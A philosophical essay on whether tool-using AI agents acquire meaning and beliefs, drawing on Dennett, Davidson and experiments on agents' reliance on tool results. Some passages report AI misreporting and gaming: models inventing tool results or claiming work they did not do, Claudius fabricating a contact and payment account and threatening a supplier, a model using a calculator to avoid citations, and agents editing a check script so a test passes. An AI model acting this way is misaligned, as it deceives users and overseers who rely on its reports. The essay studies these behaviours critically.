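*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) gives a more demanding account of meaning, on which tokens acquire meaning only when people interpret and assess them. Fenoglio argues that greater capability would not enable a system to make claims, because making a claim requires a position among others who can challenge it and hold the claimant responsible. On this account, no behaviour can show that a system has that position, though Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions might give it one.

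Exit codes often take effect with no person present. A program that updates a website overnight, for example, may receive a nonzero exit code and restore the old version. Fenoglio could reply that restoring the website is only an effect, and that people still decide whether it counts as a mistake. The argument is then about who can make claims and answer for them, which matters for some views of belief but gives no reason to think that the code merely repeats what somebody wrote.

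The objector's best answer is that a model can use such values only because it has learned the conventions from text. A model connects an exit code of 1 with a failed run because programmers have written many manuals and forum posts in which the two appear together. Without those texts, the code would be as useless to the model as the Chinese symbols were to Searle.

This objection is largely true of current models, but it also applies to people reading thermometers. A child has to learn the Celsius scale from somebody, and until she does, a reading of 19 means nothing to her. Once she has learned it, she finds out the temperature of her room from the thermometer, not from her teacher, who doesn't know it. She interprets the reading using a convention she was taught, but the reading itself depends on how warm the room is.

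An agent could even work out some conventions by trial. Suppose a tool returns numbers from 0 to 7 and nobody has documented what they mean. The agent fills the disk, clears it, removes a permission, and notes which number follows each change. It might find that 3 means a full disk. It would still have to express the discovery with words like "disk" and "full" that it learned from text. So the objection holds for most of an agent's vocabulary. How much this matters depends on whether a word can be about something through a long causal chain of other people's texts.

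### The screening-off test

The objection depends on a distinction between results that pass on someone's text and results that only use a format someone designed. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) applies Harnad's dictionary comparison to newer systems without making this distinction. On its account, retrieving documents only extends a model's statistical associations to more documents. Training on images doesn't help either, because, as Harnad argued in 2024, it replaces the Chinese-Chinese dictionary with a Chinese-image dictionary. The comparison suits a fixed set of documents or pictures, but it fits a temperature sensor less well, because the sensor's output changes when the room gets warmer and a dictionary's entries do not.

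Let T be the text that an author wrote, W the state of whatever it is about, and O the tool result. The result is mere relay if, for every text t and any two states w and w′,

P(O | do(T = t), do(W = w)) = P(O | do(T = t), do(W = w′)).

Once the author's text (T) is fixed, the state of the world (W) makes no further difference to the result (O). Philosophers of science would say that T screens off O from W.

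Suppose a search returns a page that gives a library's closing time as six o'clock. If the library closed at five but the page stayed the same, the search would still return that page. The result is therefore mere relay about the library, though not about the page itself. Looking things up in Wikipedia, an example Shanahan uses, is likewise mere relay about the things looked up.

A tool that only passes on text written by others can still meet the inward condition for a causal loop, for example if a librarian updates the library's web page whenever the opening hours change. But everything the agent learns about the hours then depends on what the librarian noticed and chose to write.

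The same applies to a person's report. If a user types "the server is down", the server's state makes no further difference to what the model receives, even if she was looking at the server as she typed. An error log she pastes in is different because she didn't write it, though she may have left out the important part.

A compiler error is harder to classify. A compiler translates a program into a form that a machine can run, and it might report an undefined variable on line 12. The compiler's developers wrote the wording of the message and the rules for producing it, but the message also depends on the program that the agent submitted, so the compiler isn't just relaying the developers' text. An objector could respond that the program is text too, and that the program and the compiler together usually determine the result, unless something like a missing library on the machine interferes.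 The error is like the answer to a long sum, which follows from what people wrote down even though nobody wrote the answer. It offers little contact with anything beyond the program, but it doesn't pass on another person's statement about the program either.

Running the program gives a clearer result. When a server can't start because port 8080 is in use, it shows an error message that somebody wrote many years ago. But even if all the code and manuals stay the same, whether the message appears depends on what else is running on the machine.

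A critic may point out that every link in a causal chain screens off the earlier ones. The light reaching a person's eyes, for example, screens off the thermometer she is reading. That is why the test has to hold fixed an author's text and not just any intermediate signal. With a temperature sensor, no such text screens off the room's temperature from the reading. Even if the manual, the software and the label on the case are held fixed, a warmer room will produce a higher number.

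### Web pages and a shop run by message

By this test, the objection is right about much of what agents read. Most web pages are mere relay about their subjects, except for parts that update automatically, such as the river level on a flood-warning site. The objection is stronger for pages written by a language model. If a text-only model wrote a restaurant review, the review may not be based on the experience of anyone who ate there. An agent that finds three such reviews may treat them as three separate sources when the same model wrote them all.

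Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) shows how far an agent can depend on relayed information. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, change the checkout prices and message customers on Slack, but it had to email people at Andon Labs, an AI safety company, to have anything moved or restocked. There was no real wholesaler; Andon Labs played the part without making this apparent to Claudius. This is almost a demonstration of the screening-off test, because emails with the same wording would have given Claudius the same information whether or not a wholesaler existed.

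Anthropic's second *Project Vend* post (2025) describes a later phase with newer models and better tools. Claudius could now use a web browser and see what it had paid for each item, and the business did much better. People still delivered the goods and stacked the shelves. When an employee reported seeing people take things without paying, Claudius asked what was missing so that it could message the thieves, though nobody had identified them. It then tried to hire the employee as a security guard at $10 an hour. An employee also convinced it, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the shop's chief executive.

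That chief executive was a second agent running on the same model. Anthropic sometimes found in the morning that the two had been messaging each other all night, with talk of "eternal transcendence". Each message was new input for the agent that received it, but didn't need to have anything to do with the fridge.

Even so, Claudius's access to the shop wasn't entirely second-hand. When it changed a price, the checkout used the new price without anyone passing it on. Some of its worst mistakes also didn't come from relayed information. In the first phase, it invented a conversation with a woman called Sarah at Andon Labs, where no such person worked, and for a time it told customers to send payments to an account that it had made up. When a real employee correctly told Claudius that there was no Sarah, it threatened to look for another restocking service. It would have done better to believe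 the relayed message.

How much an agent depends on people also varies with what its developers connect it to. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 a laptop connected to a four-legged robot. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt, and approved commands and the move to each new task. Claude got the robot's camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light) working and wrote a program to detect a beach ball, so nobody had to tell it where the ball was. It finished the five timed tasks in about 12 minutes on average, while a team of Anthropic employees working with an older Claude model had needed 264. Even with sensor readings that nobody wrote, Claude couldn't steer the robot well enough to push the ball back to its starting point.

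### People also rely on testimony

If relying on what others say or write ruled out belief, people would have few beliefs. Almost everyone knows their date of birth because somebody told them or wrote it down. Most people who believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia have never been there, and could at best cite a map or a book by someone else. Philosophers call this source of belief testimony, and it supplies most of what anyone knows about history, distant places and science. Scientists also rely on it when they use results they haven't checked.

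Floridi and colleagues accept that people can learn from testimony. Their list of ways to learn that Paris is the capital of France includes reading documents by other people whose words are grounded, as well as seeing maps and visiting the city. So they can't object to relayed text simply because it is relayed, and have to argue that testimony works for people because people also have something else. This is plausible up to a point. Someone who hears that a kettle is hot has touched hot things before, which helps her understand the warning, and she can check it by holding a hand near the kettle.

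Defenders of language models sometimes respond by comparing the models to people who lack a sense. In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, Bender (2026) objects to a comparison with Deafblind people because its proponent hasn't shown that models, like people, have inner lives and relationships. The argument from testimony relies only on the fact that people with all their senses also take most things on trust, so it doesn't need the comparison.

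The important question is whether an agent has any access of its own that helps it check and make sense of what others tell it. In software it often does, since it can check a user's claims about her server against the configuration file. It usually has no such access to kettles. A temperature probe would let it check one fact about one kettle, but it would still depend on other people's writing for what tea tastes like.

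### What tools change in the octopus argument

Bender and Koller's octopus could only listen to a cable that carried messages between two people, so every signal it received was one a person had chosen to send. In October 2026, van Duijn and colleagues considered whether the octopus argument holds for agents. An agent that deletes a file can no longer open it, and an agent that writes code can see whether the code fails when it runs. Such agents get feedback from the world on their use of words like "file" and "delete". Van Duijn and colleagues think this is the kind of connection between perception and action that sceptics had asked for, and that it weakens the argument.

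They caution that the feedback reaches the model mostly as text, and that it affects the weights only if developers use records of the agent's work for further training. They also note that the agent has no physical stakes, since it can't die or hurt itself in any meaningful sense. The point about text is weak on its own, because the senses also work in code. It also isn't obvious that contact with the world requires physical stakes. An engineer who monitors a reservoir from another country is in no danger from the water, but she can still find out how high it is. Stakes may matter more to whether an agent has goals of its own.

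In her 2026 lecture, Bender repeats the octopus argument against models whose only input is linguistic form, and describes communication as a joint activity in which people convey and recognise intentions. An operating system that reports a missing file has no intention to convey, so this account of communication doesn't settle what an agent can learn from the report. The writer Eryk Salvaggio, another sceptic, comes closer to treating agents as a new case. *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) observes that companies now sell agents more as systems that build things than as systems that know things. In Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks*, Salvaggio reports "stepping back" from the phrase "stochastic parrot" when describing agents. Bender and her co-authors introduced the phrase in 2021 for programs that produce text from statistical patterns without understanding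 it.

An agent that deletes a file and then fails to open it gets evidence that no author wrote, but it may or may not use that evidence. Van Duijn and colleagues knew of no study that tested whether acting through tools changes how a model represents the things its words describe.

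## What experiments show about how models use tool results

Researchers usually test whether an agent uses a tool result by making the result false and seeing whether the agent's answer changes. *Tools Fail* (2024), for example, gave models a broken calculator that returned wrong answers with no error message. But an agent that repeats whatever its tools return would pass this test and still be wrong whenever a tool was wrong. A better agent would also consider how good the evidence is, so experiments have to test for that too.

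### Corrupting one result in a successful run

In *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* (ICML 2026), researchers started from runs in which an agent had correctly answered a question from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions each require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. They corrupted a tool result that the answer depended on, then let the agent continue from that point with tools that worked normally. They did this 3,175 times, with three models and six kinds of corruption.

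The agents still reached the correct answer in 87.5% of the runs that the researchers judged. The choice of model mattered most. GPT-4.1 recovered 94–98% of the time, and Llama-3.3-70B 71–78%. Agents often noticed when evidence was missing or obviously irrelevant, but they usually didn't notice when it was fluent and wrong.

In most recoveries, which made up 54.8% of all runs, the agent got the right answer without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. The agent may have noticed the conflict and not written about it, or later searches may have returned enough correct text to outweigh the corrupted passage. The model may also have learned the answer in training and would have given it whatever the tool returned. This is plausible because HotpotQA dates from 2018 and Wikipedia is a standard source of training data. In such a run, the right answer would be a sign that the agent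 was not responding to the tool result. The recovery rate alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) gave agents simulated tools for weather, calendars, medical records and shopping. A random number generator produced the weather, so no model could have learned it in training. Gurram let the model write its first tool call, then changed one detail before the call ran, such as replacing London with Manchester. In that case, the agent received Manchester's weather in answer to a question about London.

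Over 1,085 pairs of runs with seven models, this raised the error rate from 52.4% to 74.5%. In the runs where every call executed without an error, the rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. Agents rarely noticed the wrong observation and repeated the call correctly. The models were mostly old, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, and the harness had faults, so these differences could explain part of the contrast with the 87.5%. Still, the contrast is roughly what one would expect if knowledge from training accounts for many of the silent recoveries.

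### When training and a tool disagree

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, dealt with this problem by first testing each model without tools. They then gave 14 models a web search, a program that runs code, and a sub-agent (a second model that summarises documents on request), and corrupted what each tool returned. The adoption rate is how often the agent's final answer contained the false content after a tool had returned it. The override rate is the adoption rate on questions the model had answered correctly without tools in at least two of three tries.

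| Tool and task | Correct without the tool | Adoption of plausible false results | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, factual questions | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent, document summaries | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code execution, arithmetic | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Without tools, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, when they were given corrupted search results. In a smaller version of the search test, four stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) adopted about half of the false answers, with override rates of 33–40%.

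So models often follow the tool even when they could have given the right answer themselves. Trusting search can be a sensible policy if search is usually right, just as it makes sense for most people to trust a calculator over their own long division. When search results were correct, the six models that Yang and colleagues checked answered 94.2% of the questions correctly, far more than they did without search.

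How much tools help also depends on the model. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Cheng, Pan and Amiri, 2026) compared seven older models' answers with and without tools. GPT-4o's two answers conflicted on 14.1% of questions. Only the answer with tools was right on 7.2% of all questions, and only the answer from memory on 2.7%. For the smaller model QwQ, the figures were 5.6% and 33.4%. An agent that uses tools badly has good reason to distrust their results.

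Models would show sensitivity to evidence by trusting a tool less when it deserves less trust, and they do this to some extent. When the false search result answered a different question, such as "11" as the name of the German chancellor, adoption dropped from 68.0% to 12.6%. In arithmetic, models resisted corrupted results more often when the corruption also reversed the sign of the answer.

Explicit information about reliability had much less effect. The adoption rate was 70.3% for search results labelled low in reliability, 74.9% for those labelled high and 75.4% for those with no label, even though the prompt told the models to consider the labels. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, found something similar with Claude Opus 5. The model had to report an item's colour code or abstain. When given a false tool record, it reported the false code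 in 14 of 24 trials, and in 15 of 24 when a wrapper marked the record "unchecked". The wrapper did reduce the model's use of correct records, from 11 of 12 trials to 3 of 12. The samples are small and the wrapper added ten fields at once, so it's hard to say which part had this effect.

How much models defer to tool results seems to depend on the task and on how the prompt introduces the information. In Yang and colleagues' arithmetic task, models adopted the same wrong numbers 40.2% of the time when they came from a tool and 1.8% of the time when they came from the user. In web search, however, the source of the false answer made almost no difference. Bronder also found that ordinary text worked as well as a tool record if the user had announced both in advance (60 of 60 trials against 57 of 60).

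### How much weight a result should get

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, put the weighing into a formula. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the correct answer before it uses a tool, q the probability that the tool's evidence would support, and r the probability it ends up with. With logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)),

logit(r) = logit(p) + λ[logit(q) − logit(p)].

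The weight λ runs from 0, where the tool's evidence has no effect, to 1, where it replaces the model's own. If p is 0.99 and q is 0.6, a weight of one half gives r ≈ 0.92, and full weight gives 0.6. Any nonzero weight on evidence weaker than the model's own makes the correct answer less likely. A model can't apply this rule directly, because it doesn't know which answer is correct, but the rule predicts where tools should make the model less accurate.

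As predicted, Qwen3-Coder-30B more often went from a right answer to a wrong one after using a tool when its own support was stronger than the estimated support from the tool. This happened in 15.2% of those cases and 0.5% of the others. Some of the gap is inevitable, since a model that starts out nearly certain has little room to become more certain. To check for this, Zhao and colleagues kept the starting confidence levels and shuffled the changes in confidence between questions. Depending on how they shuffled, 6–10% of the confident answers then fell below even odds, compared with 15.3% in the real data.

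This can happen even when the tool's output is correct. One multiple-choice question asked for the number of ways to choose 82 things from 85. The model assigned a probability of 0.99 to the correct option, which included both 98,770 and an equivalent expression. A Python calculation confirmed that both were right, but the model then switched to the option with only the number, again with a probability of 0.99.

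Agents also make the reverse mistake of ignoring good results. *PIVOT* (2026) examined 112 failed attempts at planning a trip. In 27 of them, the agent retrieved the correct value but wrote a wrong one into the final plan. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem, "belief inertia", in which agents in simulated physical environments often overlook feedback from what they have just done. Agents followed a tool less often when the evidence against it was a picture in their own input. In *ToolGate* (2026), a wrong tool output turned a correct answer about an image into a wrong one in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%).

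Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, tested whether agents learn from experience which tools to trust. The agents had three groups of equivalent scheduling tools, only one of which worked reliably at any time. The reliable group could change without warning at three points over 90 turns, and agents could detect a change only from whether their calls succeeded or failed.

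GPT-5.5 handled these changes by calling several groups of tools at once. When the reliable group changed to one that had never worked before, it still completed 87% of its tasks, but only about a quarter of its calls went to the reliable tools. Ye's accuracy score is the chance that calls picked at random, one from each period after a possible change, all went to the reliable group. GPT-5.5 scored 0.14, but this rose to 0.86 when the prompt told it to reuse the last tool that had worked and to switch after a failure. The same instruction barely helped Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.5, which went from 0.13 to 0.15. GPT-5.5 could therefore follow the changes closely but didn't do so by default, which may be sensible where extra calls have little downside.

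Developers can train a model to search more often when it is uncertain. *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (2026) did this by training an agent on estimates of how reliable its answers were. Training a model to resist false results seems harder. Yang and colleagues tried several standard training methods on web search. The best one lowered the adoption of false results by at most 4.7 percentage points, and in that case the model also became slightly less accurate with correct results.

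### What agents register and what they tell the user

A model's final answer can omit conflicts that appear in its reasoning. Two of the 14 models Yang and colleagues tested, both from the Qwen family, make their full reasoning text available. When these two models passed on a false arithmetic result, their reasoning mentioned a conflict 88–96% of the time and contained the correct value 64–73% of the time. Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated false search or code results included a warning to the user.

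Yang and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, on three models. Given one corrupted and one correct arithmetic result, the probes identified the corrupted one more than 99% of the time, including when the agent accepted both. A probe can pick up information that has no influence on the output, so the researchers also added the average difference between the two kinds of activation to the models' activations while the models generated text. Adoption generally fell, which suggests that this difference has some effect on behaviour, but accuracy clearly improved in only one of the models.

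Given these results, an agent's silence about a problem is poor evidence that it missed the problem. It is also unclear how to describe an agent whose reasoning contains the right sum but whose answer contains the wrong one, since it responded to the evidence only in its reasoning.

### Reports of tool use that never happened

Sometimes a model claims to have used a tool when it hasn't, so it has no result to respond to. In April 2025, the research group Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code on its own laptop, though it had no tool for running code. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions or said it had completed tasks when it hadn't.

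OpenAI tested whether models report tool failures honestly by disabling the browsing tool or making it return error codes. It counted a response as deceptive if the response misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions, whether or not the model intended to mislead. The deception rate was 61% for o3 and 11% for GPT-5's reasoning version. When questions asked about pictures that were missing, the rates were 87% and 9%. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks like these and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Training can therefore make a model's report depend much more on whether a tool worked, at least in situations that resemble the training.

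How often a model invents tool results can depend on its harness as well as on the model itself. Gurram found invented results in 0–42.5% of runs, depending on the model. In one experiment, the harness ran no tool call in 469 runs of proprietary models. In 462 of these, the model had written a tool call and a final answer in the same output, and the harness took the answer without running the call. The answer therefore contained whatever result the model had predicted. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs with this harness but in 93.5% with the standard function-calling interface.

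*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) reports a search of stored model answers for claims that a program had run and returned something. Two experts confirmed that the claim was false in ten cases. The search looked only for certain wordings, so it shows that models still make such false claims, but not how often.

An invented result fails the inward condition for a causal loop, even if it happens to be right, because no change in the outside thing could have altered it. The experiments don't settle whether anything inside the model distinguishes a call that ran from one that didn't. Probes like those of Yang and colleagues could test this on pairs of transcripts that differ only in whether the harness executed the call.

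### Correction with and without an outside check

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to do slightly worse on reasoning problems after reviewing their own answers without outside feedback. That finding is a poor guide to current models, because developers now train models to reason at length in writing before answering. OpenAI reports that this training teaches them to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Yang and colleagues' results are consistent with that. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B solved 91.1% of the arithmetic problems without tools, against 68.8% for the ordinary version, and adopted false results about half as often.

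Reviewing an answer can still do harm when the input contains misleading information. Zhao and colleagues took questions that three models had answered correctly and confidently, then added the same misleading clue with different framings, without running any tool. The clue changed an average of 49.8% of the answers when presented as a tool result, 69.2% when presented as a prompt for reflection, and 19.1% when the framing limited the clue's authority. These rates are high by design, because the questions came from cases where tools had already made answers worse, but the differences between framings are informative. Asking a model to reconsider seems to make it more likely to change its answer, whether or not the answer was wrong.

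Models can do much better with an outside check. In a separate run of the colour-code task, Bronder gave Claude Opus 5 a tool for verifying the code. The model called the tool and gave the correct code in all 144 trials. This result is for a checker that was always right. The instructions also differed from those in the main experiments, so the improvement can't be attributed to the tool alone.

Verifying a tool result helps less when the only available check shares the original fault. Telling six models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls lowered adoption from 40.2% to 30.4% in Yang and colleagues' arithmetic task, and from 75.4% to 70.0% in web search. In the arithmetic task, the researchers had altered every number that the code tool printed, so running the calculation again would return another wrong number. Repeating the calculation therefore lacked what Reynolds calls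 independence of the check. An agent could have exposed the fault by asking the tool to print 2 and seeing a different number.

*When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) has a useful design for separating these kinds of correction. At a chosen point in a run, the harness shows the agent an outdated or empty result while the environment stays the same. The run then splits into copies. In one, the agent carries on, and in another it either queries the environment again or reconsiders its plan using only what is already in its input. Comparing copies that start from the same state shows whether the recovery step helped or harmed that run, which an average success rate can't show.

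Even good results stop helping an agent that loses track of them. In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built a separate program that keeps a probability for every place an object might be in a simulated house. If a mug is equally likely to be in any of ten cupboards and three turn out to be empty, the program gives each remaining cupboard a probability of 1/7. Agents that could consult this program did better at tasks where they couldn't see everything at once. The agents could in principle have got the same information from their earlier observations, so the improvement suggests that they weren't making full use of those observations on their own.

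### Training on what programs do

So far the model's weights have stayed fixed. Tools might have a deeper effect if developers also train models on what happened when programs ran.

Some evidence suggests that such training affects internal states. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2024), Charles Jin and Martin Rinard trained a small model on programs that move a robot around a grid. Each program came with examples of the grid before and after it ran. Jin and Rinard could use a probe to recover the state of the grid partway through a program, although the training text never described those intermediate states. The model was text-only and didn't need tools of its own, but the before-and-after examples are the kind of data that Bender and Koller conceded would give a learner partial grounding.

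Meta's Code World Model (2025) applied a similar idea at a much larger scale. Meta trained a model with 32 billion weights on records of Python programs running, including how variables changed from line to line, and on records of agents working in software environments. The model can predict what a program does at each step, but those predictions alone don't show whether its internal states differ in kind from those of a model trained on ordinary code.

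A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same programs, one with the true execution records and one with records swapped between similar programs, and then probe both on programs neither had seen. Even this test would only show the effects of training on execution records, so it wouldn't fill the gap that van Duijn and colleagues pointed out, which concerns acting through tools. Yang and colleagues didn't fill it with their probes either, because they didn't compare the same model before and after it learned to use tools.

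### Passing the test without doing the task

Training and run-time correction both usually rely on a test as a proxy for the target, which is what somebody wants. An agent tracks the test if it changes its output in whatever way makes the test pass, and it tracks the target if it prefers passing outputs that do what the person wanted over passing outputs that don't.

Suppose a harness counts a server as repaired when a start-up script prints "running". An agent could pass by repairing the server or by editing the script so that it always prints "running". To find out whether an agent tracks the server's state or the script's output, experimenters have to create cases where the two differ, such as a fault that the script doesn't detect or a script that fails even when the server is fine.

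In Gurram's study, two ways of scoring the same Gemini-2.0-Flash runs gave very different results. A simple rule that looked for words from a reference answer gave the model 63.4%. A stricter program gave it 5.6%, after checking which tools had run, with what inputs, and whether the values in the answer came from them. The model had executed no tool in 94% of the runs, but its answers mentioned the right city or event. Nothing suggests that the model was aiming at the simple rule, but a developer who used that rule to reward answers in training would have rewarded invented results.

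A model can also claim in a written report to have done work that it didn't do. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a case in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro analysed two old texts about heredity and environment. The model's report described a robustness check based on a catalogue of 30 passages from one text and 14 from the other. The code it had run contained no such catalogue, only about 20 scores that the agent itself had assigned. An AI grader gave the report full marks without comparing it with the code.

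A model can also use a real tool call to deceive. OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 Thinking used a calculator tool to avoid giving citations, and this is one of the deceptive behaviours it tests its models for. Checking only whether a tool ran wouldn't catch this.

One possible remedy is to train models to report their own shortcuts. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early experiment with this approach. These reports may be accurate, or they may only satisfy the grader. If the grader can't see what the agent did, a model could learn to confess whatever the grader expects.

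An agent that games a test can still be sensitive to evidence. To edit the start-up script, it has to read the script, find the line that matters, change it and check that the word now appears. At each step, its next action depends on what the tools returned. This is good evidence that the agent keeps track of the script, but it is no evidence that the agent keeps track of the server.

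## Belief as the best explanation of behaviour

An agent that edits a start-up script until the script prints "running" behaves as if it had beliefs about the script. For an interpretationist, having those beliefs is little more than behaving this way, provided that attributing them to the agent explains its behaviour better than anything else would. On this view, how the agent behaves matters more than how the model computes its next token. Tools could still make a difference, because they let the agent do more and give observers more to judge it by.

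### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known version of interpretationism in *True Believers* (1981). He describes three ways to predict what something will do. The physical stance is to apply the laws of physics to whatever the thing is made of. The design stance is to assume that it will work as intended, so people can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. The intentional stance is to treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will pursue what it wants in light of what it believes. Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense.

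This looks too generous, because a lectern stays where we would expect it to if it believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to remain there. Dennett answers that the intentional stance gains us nothing here, because everybody already knew the lectern would stay put. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* adds the condition that attributing beliefs and desires should unify different cases of behaviour. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many sights and smells. No single chemical explanation covers just those cases, but a desire for food does. A thermostat does badly by this standard, because one mechanism explains every movement of its switch.

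A server agent does better. It can find out which port to use by reading a configuration file, listing the open ports or trying connections until one works, and it can write each command in several ways. Someone who calculated every token probability could predict its commands more exactly than someone using the intentional stance, but might not notice that in all these runs the agent finds out the port and then uses it. Dennett makes this point with Martians who predict the stock market from the movements of particles. They miss a real pattern if they don't see that a broker could order the same 500 shares with countless different movements of the fingers and vocal cords.

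### From a thermostat to a server

Dennett, half in jest, credits a thermostat with a few beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. But the thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. Attached to different equipment, the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. Its workings support only a belief that something is too F and that doing K would help, where F is some unspecified property and K some unspecified action.

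Dennett then gives the thermostat more connections, including an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is probably cold in December. It also chooses the boiler's fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. With each addition, the device could do fewer other jobs equally well, and nobody could now expect it to work if it were attached to a train.

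In symbols, let R₀ be the set of readings of the device's states that fit its original workings, and let R₁, R₂ and so on be the sets that remain after each addition. Then

R₀ ⊇ R₁ ⊇ R₂ ⊇ …

Dennett thinks only one interpretation of the device eventually remains in practice, though never in principle. We then say the device has beliefs about heat and about this very room, partly because we can't imagine it working anywhere else.

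An agent whose only tool accepts a number and returns "free" or "in use" is close to the simple thermostat. Its behaviour is as consistent with assigning lockers in a gym as with assigning ports on a server. If it also has tools for listing programs, reading configuration files and opening network connections, its behaviour is no longer consistent with assigning lockers.

A language model differs from a thermostat even without tools, though. It has learned a huge number of relations between "port" and words such as "firewall" and "socket", and lockers don't fit those either. So training on text may already be enough, for practical purposes, to make network ports the best reading of its general talk about ports. It can't settle which server a particular output is about, or whether the output is about any actual server. Here the tools in the server example help:

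| Rival reading of "the port is 9090" | Behaviour that counts against it |
|---|---|
| Documents about such servers usually give 9090 | The agent first guesses 8080 and switches to 9090 only after reading this server's file |
| The file contains the characters "9090" | When the server won't start after a successful edit, the agent treats the job as unfinished |
| Somebody intended the server to use 9090 | The agent starts the server and checks that it accepts connections on 9090 |

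A rival explanation that is harder to rule out is that the agent's states are only about tool results, and that it wants to see a result with no error. This explains very well why the agent rewrites the start-up script. It explains less well why an agent that sees no error still opens a connection to make sure. Each independent way of checking the server makes it harder to explain the agent's behaviour through the output of any one tool. But a tool can rule out an explanation only if it influences what the agent does.

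Even a well-equipped agent's behaviour fits more than one interpretation of what its beliefs are about. If the harness secretly ran every command on a copy of the user's machine, the agent would behave the same way, and its states would presumably be about the copy. Dennett accepts something similar for the thermostat, whose belief is about a particular boiler because it controls that boiler.

On this view, errors don't count against belief as long as they have an intelligible origin. In Dennett's example, a man believes something false because he correctly believes that Jones, who is clever and honest, told him so. An agent that repeats a corrupted search result fits this pattern. An agent that writes the right sum in its reasoning but the wrong one in its answer is harder to interpret. Dennett thinks that when people seem to deceive themselves or hold contradictory beliefs, there may be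 no fact about exactly what they believe, and he could say the same of the agent.

### Davidson's second speaker

Donald Davidson was also an interpretationist, but he required more than successful prediction. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) contrasts him with David Lewis. Davidson's interpreter has to work out a speaker's beliefs, desires and meanings from behaviour alone, while Lewis's may use all the physical facts. Lewis's interpreter could therefore use probes of a model's activations as evidence, but Davidson's could not, and would need to see how the system's words relate to its surroundings.

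Davidson's demand grew out of a disagreement with his teacher W. V. O. Quine, which James describes in *Triangulation, the Third Dogma, and the Problem of Objectivity*. When someone sees a rabbit and comments on it, a chain of causes runs from the rabbit through the light to her eyes. Quine thought the cause that matters for interpreting her was the stimulation of her senses, while Davidson thought it was the rabbit. But every link in the chain helped to cause the comment, so Davidson needed a reason to pick the rabbit.

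Davidson found it in a second speaker. *Triangulating on Thought and Norms* describes the arrangement as a triangle. The object is at the top, a causal chain runs from it down to each of the two speakers, and their responses to each other form the base. The two chains meet at the object, which is therefore what the speakers are talking about. Davidson called this triangulation. In a passage that James quotes in *Triangulating Triangulation*, he insisted that it gives the speakers' language its content, rather than merely helping people grasp a meaning that was already there.

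Suppose a user's browser shows a blank page, her agent receives a "connection refused" message, and the two discuss what is wrong. Causal chains from the server reach her through a screen and the agent as tokens, so the two are responding to the same object as well as to each other. A text-only model could not have done this with her in this way.

Davidson probably wouldn't have accepted the case. He thought that having any beliefs requires the concept of objective truth, which is the idea that things may not be as one takes them to be. He also thought that only communication can provide this concept. An agent that replaces 8080 with 9090 might have it, or might just produce a different number. One objection to the argument itself is that perhaps a creature needs only the ability to triangulate, even if it has never done so. Another is that the two speakers may also receive similar sensory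 stimulation, in which case the triangle doesn't by itself show that they mean the object.

Davidson applied the demand to computers in a 1990 essay on Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a computer and a person and tries to tell them apart. He objected that conversation alone can't show what the computer's words are about, or whether they are about anything. To interpret a speaker, one has to see what in the shared world causes her to respond as she does, and a transcript doesn't show this. Davidson accepted judging the computer from the outside, but thought the judge needed to observe more than typed messages.

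Tool use makes the missing evidence available, because an engineer can move the server to port 7070, ask the agent again and see whether its answer changes. This test would be pointless with a text-only model, which the move couldn't affect. But Davidson also required a history of dealings with other speakers and with objects, and an agent that first encountered this server a minute ago has very little history with it. *Davidson's Triangulation and Artificial Intelligence* concludes that AI risks remaining a "semantic zombie" without such a history and a causal connection to a shared world.

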